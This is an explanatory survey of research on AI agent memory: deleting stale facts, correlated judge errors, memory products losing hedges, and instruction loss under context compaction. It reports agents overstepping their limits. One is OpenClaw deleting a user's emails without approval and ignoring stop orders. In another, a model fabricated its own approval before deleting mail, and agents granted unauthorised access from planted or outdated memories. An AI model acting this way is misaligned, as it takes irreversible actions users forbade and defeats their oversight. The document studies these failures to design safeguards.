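Some of the models are old, and the soft retention and gate results come only from GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. But newer models wouldn't necessarily change the findings. With the flat context, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini, though its reasoning was turned off, and no model can recover a deleted fact from the remaining text.

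Vinayaka also tested for the effect on MemoryAgentBench, a test set from other researchers. With all prompts fixed in advance, accuracy on 100 new questions was 0.20 with the flat context and 0.23 with deletion, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The extracting model had found the necessary evidence for only 26 of the 100 questions, which left few where deletion could make a difference.

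An earlier run on the same benchmark, with a prompt tuned on the test questions, produced a more natural example of a false drop. Some questions needed two facts about different things, but the extracting model often put both in one group, as if they were conflicting versions of the same fact. A rule then deleted all but the latest fact in each group, which lowered accuracy from 0.09 to 0.04. When the model instead extracted the facts for one step of the question at a time, deletion raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.28.

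### When deletion is worth the risk

The asymmetry between the two errors can be turned into a rule. Suppose a false drop costs $D$, a false keep costs $K$, and a correct decision costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the fact is stale, deleting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$ and keeping it has an expected cost of $pK$. Deleting is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)D < pK \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{D}{D+K}$$

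If dropping a current fact and keeping a stale one are equally harmful, the system should delete whenever the fact is more likely stale than not. If a false drop is four times as harmful, the probability $p$ that the fact is stale has to exceed 0.8. If it is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.95.

Vinayaka's targeted test allows a rough estimate of the ratio of harm from false drops to harm from false keeps. With perfect labels, deletion raised Haiku's score by 0.202 on the full set. Assuming about the same gain on the 150 questions, false drops at a 40% rate lowered the score by about 0.235 and false keeps by about 0.095, a ratio of 2.5. At a 20% rate, the ratio is about 7. A factor of four is therefore plausible for this benchmark, though the benchmark counts every wrong answer equally. An agent that forgets a nut allergy does more harm than one that forgets a favourite colour, so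 a sensible system would use different thresholds for different kinds of fact. Storing the old record instead of erasing it makes a false drop less harmful if someone can notice and reverse it, which lowers the threshold.

The rule depends on the probability that a fact flagged by the judge is stale, which can be much lower than the judge's accuracy.

### Why an accurate judge can be wrong half the time

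The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pairs of facts, of which 100 conflict. It catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. That gives 90 correct flags and, because there are 1,900 pairs without a conflict, 95 wrong ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90+95} \approx 49\%$$

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and here it is far below 80%. If a false drop does four times as much harm as a false keep, acting on every flag would do $95 \times 4 = 380$ units of harm, while ignoring every flag would do 90. To reach 80% precision while still catching 90 conflicts, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about 22 of the 1,900 pairs, or 1.2%.

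Another option is to ask a second judge with the same error rates and delete only if both agree. If their errors are independent, both judges correctly flag 81 conflicts and wrongly flag about 5 pairs, so precision rises to 94%. This misses nine more conflicts, but those are false keeps, which do less harm than false deletions.

Almost all of this improvement comes from the assumption that the judges make their mistakes independently. If each wrongly flags a share $f$ of the pairs without a conflict, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both wrongly flag is

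$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

With independent errors, only the $f^2$ remains, which is 0.25% here. Even a modest correlation adds a term several times larger.

### How correlated real judges are

The closest evidence to a contradiction judge comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first one implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had given their own answer, and the majority answer counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

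$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. In about half of these, they reported a contradiction, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. In a memory system, that shared error is a false flag, which could lead to a false drop. Some of these cases are debatable, since most came from the third of the pairs on which people disagreed most.

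Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

These models are now old, but the problem may be worse with stronger ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was wrong too in 64% of cases, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more similar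 errors. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

The table applies these correlations to the illustrative example. It assumes that the same correlation holds for false flags and for missed conflicts.

| Judges and error correlation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
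|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Two judges, 0 | 81 | 5 | 94% |
| Two judges, 0.07 | 82 | 11 | 88% |
| Two judges, 0.39 | 85 | 40 | 68% |
| Two judges, 0.56 | 86 | 55 | 61% |

A second judge still helps at realistic correlations, but neither 68% nor 61% meets the threshold of 0.8. The table's correlation of 0.07 is the average that Hossain and colleagues found between a frontier model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. A real pair of this kind would have worse error rates than the example assumes, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. A majority vote of six frontier judges and five small ones was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

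Many developers would rather use a cascade, which consults an expensive judge only when a cheap one is unsure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades on grading answers against written criteria. One of the cheap judges was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with an expected 50.3% if errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human graders may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Cascades that began with Jev saved money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much, but their accuracy beat the best single judge's by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

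### A judge that deletes on a hint

*Suggested Is Not Superseded* (Chen and Le, 2026) tested the decision to retire a remembered fact, which none of the studies above did. It used Jev and 500 pairs of statements built from the *STALE* benchmark, and separated changes that the new statement establishes from changes it only suggests. In the running example, "I moved to Austin" establishes that the Boston address is out of date, while "I've been looking at flats in Austin" only suggests that it may soon be. If annotators have to assume something unstated to conclude that the fact has changed, they must label the change as suggested.

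Of the 179 test pairs that *STALE* counts as changes, only 72 met the stricter standard. This is partly because *STALE* deliberately includes changes that follow indirectly from something else, and the stricter standard excludes these.

Jev caught 93.1% of the established changes and wrongly retired no facts in the 141 pairs where a later remark from the same conversation changed nothing. But it also retired 39.2% of the facts whose change was only suggested. With four other mistakes, that made 67 justified retirements and 42 unjustified ones, a precision of 61%. Giving Jev a third option, for changes that need confirmation, reduced premature retirements to 15.5% and raised precision to 76%, still below 80%. It also lowered the share of established changes caught to 77.8%, and raising the score at which Jev retires a fact had nearly the same effect as adding the option. Some of the facts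 retired on a hint may have been out of date, so the probability that a retired fact is stale is somewhat higher than these precision figures.

Chen and Le also tried a cascade that passed uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 5. It retired 6.5% of the facts with suggested changes on the data they used to choose it, but 26.8% on new data, the same as Jev alone with a higher threshold. The new data included only 41 suggested changes and 20 established ones, so the test could have missed a small advantage for the cascade.

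A judge can look more accurate than it is if the reference answers come from other models that make the same errors. Most of the answers counted as correct in this study are majority votes of three language models. One of the researchers checked 20 of these at random and disagreed with five. Among 27 uncertain pairs in the new data, Sonnet disagreed with the models' majority on 7 and with a human annotator on 10. This comparison is tentative because it rests on one person's labels.

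Chen and Le recommend that a memory system keep the stored fact and attach any suggested change to it as pending evidence. The remark about looking at flats would then be attached to the Boston address, and an agent about to order a lamp could ask whether the user has moved.

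## How memory products turned a tentative remark into an access right

A hint can be stored with a fact as pending evidence, but this works only while the hint is still marked as one. Consolidation can remove that mark, because summarisers tend to drop words such as "probably" and "someone mentioned" when they turn a conversation into short entries. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how an agent uses the resulting entries to decide who gets access to what.

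The agent in these experiments handles access requests from an employee called Alice. It compares her clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner, from lowest to highest) with the level a resource requires, then grants or denies the request. If it can't reliably determine her clearance, it escalates the request instead.

### A clearance that was once true

The failure can happen without an attacker. Kwon wrote four conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is now an admin, and the conversation then moves to other topics. Later, her actual clearance is only viewer. Kwon gave each conversation to Mem0 and to LangMem, LangChain's memory library, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide four requests using what each product had stored.

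When the same conversation mentioned that Alice had lost her admin role, both products recorded the change and the agent made no wrong grants. When the loss was mentioned in a session the products never received, both kept the promotion as a plain fact. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. A conflict check like Mem0's old update step couldn't have helped, because the store held nothing that conflicted.

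The two products' results differ by a single request, which is too small a difference to rank them. Kwon designed the conversations to produce this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice.

Mem0's entry included a date ("Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026"), although Kwon writes that the stored fact does not show its age. The entry did not show whether anyone had checked her clearance since then. LangMem's entry said the promotion happened "last week", which becomes misleading once another week passes.

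### What the rewriting removed

In a second experiment, Kwon planted one false remark about Alice in five different wordings. In one version, the remark came between a complaint about the coffee machine and a goodbye. Both products turned all five into confident statements that Alice had become an admin. A comparison store saved each message word for word, along with the speaker.

Most of the planted remarks were casual, although Kwon describes them as hedged. One of them, "Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", expresses no doubt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the products removed the speaker and the setting than that they removed uncertainty.

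A smaller test of Zep, with twelve invented people, did use real hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it stated "rumor has it" claims as fact in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the speaker from an attributed claim in all 12. Zep also kept the original messages, but an agent that retrieves only the extracted fact won't see them.

*FACTWASH* (2026) examines the same loss in a collection of memory entries. Kwon (2026) reports in *Explicit, Not Longer* that 55% of the entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the signs of how certain the claim was or where it came from, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. An unmodified copy of Mem0 also showed the loss.

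The word-for-word store preserved the evidence that the remark was casual, but only one of the five models, Sonnet, acted on it. Sonnet granted none of the unauthorised requests. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of all requests, the same share as with Mem0's rewritten entry.

### Confident wording against a named source

Rewriting can change both the named source of a claim and how confident it sounds, so Kwon varied them separately. Each version described Alice as an admin, though she was a viewer. Kwon put these statements directly into the agent's prompt, without a memory product, and each model decided 72 requests per version. The table shows the percentage each model wrongly granted. The "reportedly" row comes from a companion test of the same size.

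| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement, no source | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat statement, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat statement, false "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
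| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |

The recurring 81% is the share of requests for which the false clearance was high enough and the true one was too low, so a model that scored 81% had relied on the false clearance every time it could. Kwon's other access experiments used different mixes of requests, so the same behaviour gave 67%, 72% or 77%. Because the score depends on the mix, the useful comparison is between rows.

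Confident wording in the memory had a large effect on whether the models granted access, but the named source had almost none. Only Haiku became noticeably more careful when the memory attributed the claim to a user. A false reference to an official system didn't make the models more likely to grant access, because they already acted on the claim whenever they could, even when no source was given.

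Kwon found that the source also made little difference in a second task, where an agent approved spending based on an inflated budget figure. Hedges were less effective there, with "probably" reducing Sonnet's wrong approvals only from 38% to 33%.

Four of the five models treated "reportedly" as a flat statement, an important exception to the rule that hedges make agents careful. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt in their explanations. Sonnet mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 explanations but still granted the requests. Other hearsay phrases had no stable effect across models. Sonnet granted no requests when the wording was "I heard", while Llama acted on it as if it were fact. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better, wrongly granting 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings.

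A simpler explanation for these results would be that the models tend to approve requests. Kwon tested this by making Alice a real admin and giving the agent a false memory that she was only a viewer. All three models tested then denied every legitimate request they saw. When the memory was hedged with "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests instead, but GPT-4o-mini still denied them all. A confidently worded false memory can therefore block legitimate access as easily as it can grant unauthorised access.

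These results come from one researcher's invented scenarios, and several of the models date from 2024. Kwon also ran the models at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the percentages describe these prompts and don't measure chance variation. But the gap between confident and hedged wording remained when Kwon reran part of the test on three models at a higher temperature.

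### The same failure in company records

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a larger test by other researchers that supports the main point, again without an attacker. One model maintained a memory of who was allowed to do what as a company's permissions changed. A second model then acted on requests using only that memory.

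In one case, a buyer has permission to order lunches and coffee, and an amendment later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The record doesn't change the buyer's permission, but the first model adds its wording to the stored permission. When a request for reception refreshments arrives, the second model places the order.

When the first model updated structured records step by step, it created false permissions for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. The acting models used a false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the acting models made the same mistake in 1 of 390 trials. The histories are synthetic, but the comparison changes only the memory, so it is strong evidence that the memory caused the wrong actions.

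Cerruti and colleagues also fed the agent's own action log back into its memory. The memory model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 when the log entries had no content. Mem0 gives an agent's statements the same weight as a user's, and this result makes that decision look riskier. Agents also carried out fewer legitimate requests, which was the larger effect.

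### Warning the agent

An obvious remedy is to leave the stored entry unchanged and tell the agent that nobody has verified it. Kwon tried this with a passive tag, which describes the entry but doesn't tell the agent what to do. The table compares wrong grants in two experiments with the harm the tag did when the memory was correct.

| Model | Wrong grants, clearance written by Kwon | Wrong grants, clearance stored by Mem0 | Correct memories needlessly escalated |
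|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, no tag | 77% | 72% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, tag | 18% | 52% | 42% |
| Haiku 4.5, tag | 33% | 46% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tag | 71% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tag | 77% | 32% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, tag | 77% | 34% | 0% |

Sonnet benefited most from the tag in the first experiment and least in the second. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that responds to a tag on one entry will respond to a tag on another. Even when the tag reduced wrong grants, it could make the agent escalate requests it should have granted.

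Kwon then replaced the tag with an instruction not to trust the memory and to escalate if the decision depended on it. Wrong grants of access fell to zero on all five models, but every model also escalated every request when the memory was correct. The memory was the only evidence of Alice's clearance, so the instruction required escalation. Such an instruction could be useful as an emergency stop, but it can't separate correct memories from incorrect ones.

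*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with general warnings on seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pair of histories contained the same claim, made once by the user and once by a source that couldn't authorise the action. When the stored memory omitted the source, the models acted about half the time, whether or not they should have. Warning them that memory may be unreliable lowered that rate to 26.2% when acting was wrong and 26.1% when it was right.

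Stating the source in the memory's text reduced wrong actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%. Sources influenced these models more than they did Kwon's, but the models still acted on many claims they should have ignored.

Correct labels that showed what each memory could authorise worked much better. Wrong actions fell to 5.8%, while right ones rose slightly to 53.9%. The labels helped because they differed between memories, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them. GPT-5.4 mini still acted wrongly in 33.1% of cases, so a label that the model merely reads doesn't reliably prevent wrong actions. In some designs, the program also enforces these limits. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), for example, rechecks a memory's permitted uses at each tool call.

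### Writing more careful records

It may be better to keep information in the summary than to try to restore it later with warnings. Kwon changed the summariser's instructions to preserve any hedge or attribution. On uncertain hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The summariser kept confident statements confident, and the agent still acted on them without errors. This was a small test of a prompt, and some hedges still disappeared.

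The format of the entry also matters if another model will shorten it later. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets or in a separate field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then shortened eight notes to 25 or 12 words. With Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases when it was in a field and 14.4% when it was in brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. A preregistered repeat on 60 new claims found almost the same advantage for the field with Haiku. A separate field helps under such tight limits, but Haiku still lost the doubt, or the whole claim, most of the time.

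Instructions to the summariser can also increase unauthorised actions. Cerruti and colleagues told the memory model to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. Unauthorised actions fell from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance, but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity. There, the instruction made the model produce more malformed updates, which the program rejected, so outdated permissions stayed in place.

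Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of new messages lowered the average rate of unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, at up to three times the input cost. The program has to keep the original history to do this, and later updates can reintroduce errors into the memory.

Yang and colleagues' TrustMem trains the summariser instead of relying on instructions. For each new piece of text, a small model, Qwen3-4B, proposes several edits to the memory. A separate language model, the verifier, then scores each edit on whether the resulting memory contains the important information from the text, preserves valid older entries, and adds only what the text or the old memory supports.

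Training rewards the small model for high verifier scores and for correct answers to later questions. It also compares the best and worst alternatives for the same text and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. For this comparison, the verifier only has to rank the two correctly, even if its scores are inaccurate.

The verifier raised the average score on a set of memory tasks. The full method scored 66.3, compared with 60.3 when the verifier's scores served only as a reward and 58.7 without the verifier's reward. These scores measure how useful the memory was, and the researchers don't report separate error rates for the two reduced versions.

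Compared with the best competing system for each type of error, TrustMem had 40.1% fewer updates with major omissions, 79.1% fewer with corruption and 50.0% fewer with invention. Corruption and invention were already rare, so nearly all the absolute benefit was in omissions, which fell by about 5 percentage points. On *HaluMem*, TrustMem still missed 48.6% of the required updates, compared with 51.1% for the next best system.

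TrustMem's low corruption rate, 0.14%, may not include cases where a summariser turned doubt into certainty. The grading prompt covers missing, altered and unsupported facts, but its list of important information doesn't mention how sure the speaker was, so an update that shortened "Alice is probably an admin" to "Alice is an admin" could pass. A stricter verifier might catch this, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that more detailed checking can reject valid memories, and that models differ in how reliably they reject unsupported ones.

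None of these methods can detect a change that never reaches the memory system. "Alice was promoted to admin" was accurate when Mem0 recorded it, and a perfect summariser would have stored it too. The agent needs information from outside the memory system to discover that she has since lost the role.

### Checking a second source

Kwon gave the agent that information by adding a company directory of clearances. In 30 requests for each of three models, the memory listed Alice as an admin and the directory listed her as a viewer. All three models decided every request correctly without escalating any. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. The instruction to distrust memory wasn't necessary, because the agent followed the directory even when the memory came without a warning.

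However, the directory was always correct, and the prompt described it as authoritative. If the administrator who revoked Alice's role had forgotten to update the directory, it would have matched the outdated memory. It would also have matched if someone had filled it in from the agent's own notes. As with two judges, a second source helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's errors.

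The program also has to fetch the directory entry itself. In the test of wording and source, all five models acted on a memory that falsely cited a "system of record". An attacker who can write to memory could therefore supply both the false clearance and its apparent confirmation.

If a reliable directory is available, the agent has little reason to use a remembered clearance. Ordinary code could look up Alice's current level and compare it with the level the resource requires. Many other facts are not in any directory. An agent sending a lamp to a remembered address may have no official record to check, but it can ask the user to confirm the address before placing the order.

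## The deleted inbox and its laboratory repeat

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her agent to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted email without asking. Yue concluded that compaction had dropped the instruction. A later experiment showed that compaction can drop such an instruction, though it can't establish that this happened in Yue's case.

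### What Yue's posts show

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It is most useful when it has full access to the user's files and accounts (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue wrote on X, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, that she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

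Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands through a program that manages Gmail. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it at 6:01 not to do that. By 6:03 she had told it twice more to stop. The commands continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

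Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It added that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Users can usually restore trashed and archived emails, so Yue may have permanently lost fewer than that.

### What compaction does not explain

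Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This fits how OpenClaw worked at the time. According to its documentation from earlier that month (OpenClaw, 2026), the program compacts automatically and may then retry the original request from the compacted version. It can also give the model a turn before compaction to save notes to disk. codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, found from the code that the model itself decides what to keep in that turn. Yue's instruction therefore had at most two chances to survive, and both depended on a language model treating it as important.

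The summary would settle the question, but neither Yue nor the OpenClaw project appears to have published it or any technical post-mortem. The agent's "Yes, I remember" is weak evidence against her account, because her question had just repeated the instruction and a model can easily claim to remember something it has only just read.

Compaction may not have been the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone on X asked Yue whether the agent's configuration files told it to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured that part out. With her own instruction gone, a leftover instruction to be proactive could have encouraged the agent to act.

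The agent also didn't obey new orders to stop. Losing an old instruction doesn't explain this, but the acting model may not have received the new messages until it finished its run. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes a reply on X claiming that OpenClaw aborts its current task when the user sends the single word "stop". Yue sent longer messages, such as "Stop don't do anything". If the reply is right, a working emergency stop existed, but she didn't know the exact command. PC Gamer also cautions that the whole story could be invented.

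### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The acting model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It could list, read, delete and send messages, and its deletions took effect without further checks.

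Wang and colleagues asked the model to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. Whenever it paused, a script sent a message telling it to keep going, but never one approving a deletion. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued the session from each one with five different short messages, such as "Continue.", which gave 100 sessions.

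| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the instruction was missing from the summary. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the original request was for suggestions. The model then deleted ten emails.

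The prompt gives the summariser a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but only 5 of the 20 summaries kept this instruction. The model deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) that used those summaries and in 28 of the 75 (37%) that used the others. Losing the instruction made deletion much more likely, though the model still deleted nothing in most of those sessions.

The comparison with the period before compaction is weaker than it looks. The count of zero deletions before compaction comes from 20 separate runs, each counted five times, and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The model had also read much of the inbox by the time the later stage began, and might have been more likely to start deleting then even without compaction.

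Restating the instruction is a better test, because the sessions compared started from the same summaries and mailbox and differed only in whether the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Deletions fell by more than half when the user repeated it, which is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of them.

The remaining 13 sessions show that having the instruction in the context isn't enough. In one failure, the model itself wrote something resembling an approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

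### Five kinds of side constraint

Wang and colleagues then built ConPact, a larger test suite, to measure how well side constraints in general survive compaction. They sorted the constraints by what each one governs.

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Keep my phone number out of files |
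| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Write only in bullet points |

The suite has three constraints of each kind. The main test used 50 histories from each of three settings (chat, tool use and web research), and each history was about 100,000 tokens long. The researchers tested every constraint with every history by adding it to the first user message, which gave 750 cases per setting. Each constraint included a statement that it applied for the rest of the session.

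Retention and compliance are measured separately. For retention, GPT-5.4 judges whether a reader could recover the constraint from the summary. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries in a blind check, so judge error is probably a small concern here. Judging retention is much easier than judging whether two facts conflict, because what to look for is specified in advance.

To test compliance, a model reads the context and chooses between two responses to a new request, one of which breaks the constraint. For example, if the user has asked to see emails before they are sent and then says to email Sarah, the model can show a draft or send the email. A model that guesses will comply about half the time, so a raw compliance score can seem acceptable even when the constraint is no longer in the context.

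For six constraints where a violation is easy to recognise, the researchers therefore also let the model respond freely and call tools. The table compares the two methods on these six constraints, using the tool-use histories.

| What the model reads | Compliance, two choices | Compliance, free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 66.0% | 73.4% |
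| Summary of the history with the constraint | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added after it | 97.0% | 99.7% |

To correct for lucky compliance, Wang and colleagues calculate effective retention, which is the share of the possible improvement that survives compaction:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{\text{summary} - \text{no constraint}}{\text{constraint added after summary} - \text{no constraint}}$$

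For the two-choice test in the table, this is $(49.3 - 43.3)/(97.0 - 43.3)$, or about 11%. For free responses it is about 5.5%, so after compaction the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the constraint. The free-response scores exclude answers that the judge couldn't classify, but the full history would still be more than 20 points ahead if all of these counted in favour of the summary and against the full history.

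Even with the constraint still in the full history (second row of the table), the model broke it in about a quarter of free responses and a third of two-choice questions. Compaction worsens a problem that long contexts already have, so a larger context window that postponed compaction wouldn't solve it.

### How much the summaries kept

Wang and colleagues compared eight methods of shortening a history. In six of them, a model writes a summary using either a general prompt from Anthropic or the prompt OpenClaw uses, which comes from an agent framework called Pi. Of the other two, one keeps only the last five turns, and the other removes individual tokens that a small classifier rates as unimportant. For five of the eight methods, the table shows the share of constraints that survived.

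| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Retention averaged 17% across all eight methods and three settings, but results varied widely. The two methods without summaries kept almost nothing, the four combinations with open-weight models averaged about 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 50%. GPT-5.4 mini had a harder task because its histories were 220,000 tokens long, although the researchers tested it on fewer cases.

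Even the best combination, GPT-5.4 mini with the Pi prompt, was unreliable. It kept nearly every constraint in the research histories, which had only one or two user messages each, but lost nearly every one in the chats. Wang and colleagues assembled each 100,000-token chat from about 128 separate conversations, so a constraint in the first message was followed by hundreds of unrelated requests. Few people use one chat window like this, and a summariser might reasonably treat some of the early instructions as out of date. The low chat scores may therefore overstate the problem for ordinary users. But retention was also low, at 28.6% or less, in a separate set of coding tasks where the constraints occurred naturally.

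Longer histories made the loss worse. In the tool-use setting, retention was about 90% for a history of 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. The summaries hardly grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so each instruction shared nearly the same space with about ten times as much material. This could explain why Yue's routine worked on her test inbox, where compaction may never have run, and failed on the real one.

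Retention also depended on where the user stated the constraint. With the same model and prompt, retention in the tool-use histories was 36% when the constraint came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The researchers think the model picks up constraints more easily when they are close to the instruction to summarise, which follows the history. A user who states a rule at the start of a long job, as Yue did, puts it where retention was lowest.

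Users can only modestly improve the chance that a rule is retained. Calling the rule an important constraint raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with the Pi prompt, and repeating it in several messages helped until the benefit levelled off. Instructing the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, but more than 60% of the constraints were still lost with each model.

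### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to keep constraints in a separate list rather than rely on the summary for them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, builds the list during the conversation.

1. After each user message, the small model reads that message, the assistant message before it and the current list. It uses the assistant message only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
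2. It decides whether the user has given an instruction that would still apply several turns later, even if the user had moved on to an unrelated question. If this is unclear, it extracts nothing.
3. For each constraint it finds, it returns a one-sentence version and the words in the user's message that support it. It leaves out any that the list already contains.
4. The program adds the new constraints to the list.
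5. When compaction runs, the program places the list after the summary.

If $C(H^t)$ is the summary of the history up to turn $t$ and $S^t$ is the list, the acting model continues from

$$\hat{H}^t_E = C(H^t) \oplus S^t$$

where $\oplus$ means that the program joins the two texts. The summariser never rewrites the list, so a later round of compaction can't remove anything from it.

| Setting | Retention, summary | Retention, list | Compliance, summary | Compliance, summary and list |
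|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

These figures are averages over the open-weight summarisers and the two methods without summaries. The small model does well partly because it looks for one kind of information in one message at a time, which is easier than selecting from the whole history, as a summariser must. The extra work took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history.

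The compliance figures come from the two-choice test and probably overstate how well the list would work in a case like Yue's. In the inbox experiment, the model still deleted email in 13% of sessions when the user restated the instruction after the summary, which is close to what the list does. The extractor also did worst on constraints on actions, missing about 12% of them, and these constraints are the most likely to prevent a consequential action.

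The extractor might not have extracted Yue's instruction, because it is prompted to skip instructions that apply only to the current task, and "don't action until I tell you to" could mean only that inbox. Wang and colleagues tested the extractor on the three sets of histories but not on the inbox.

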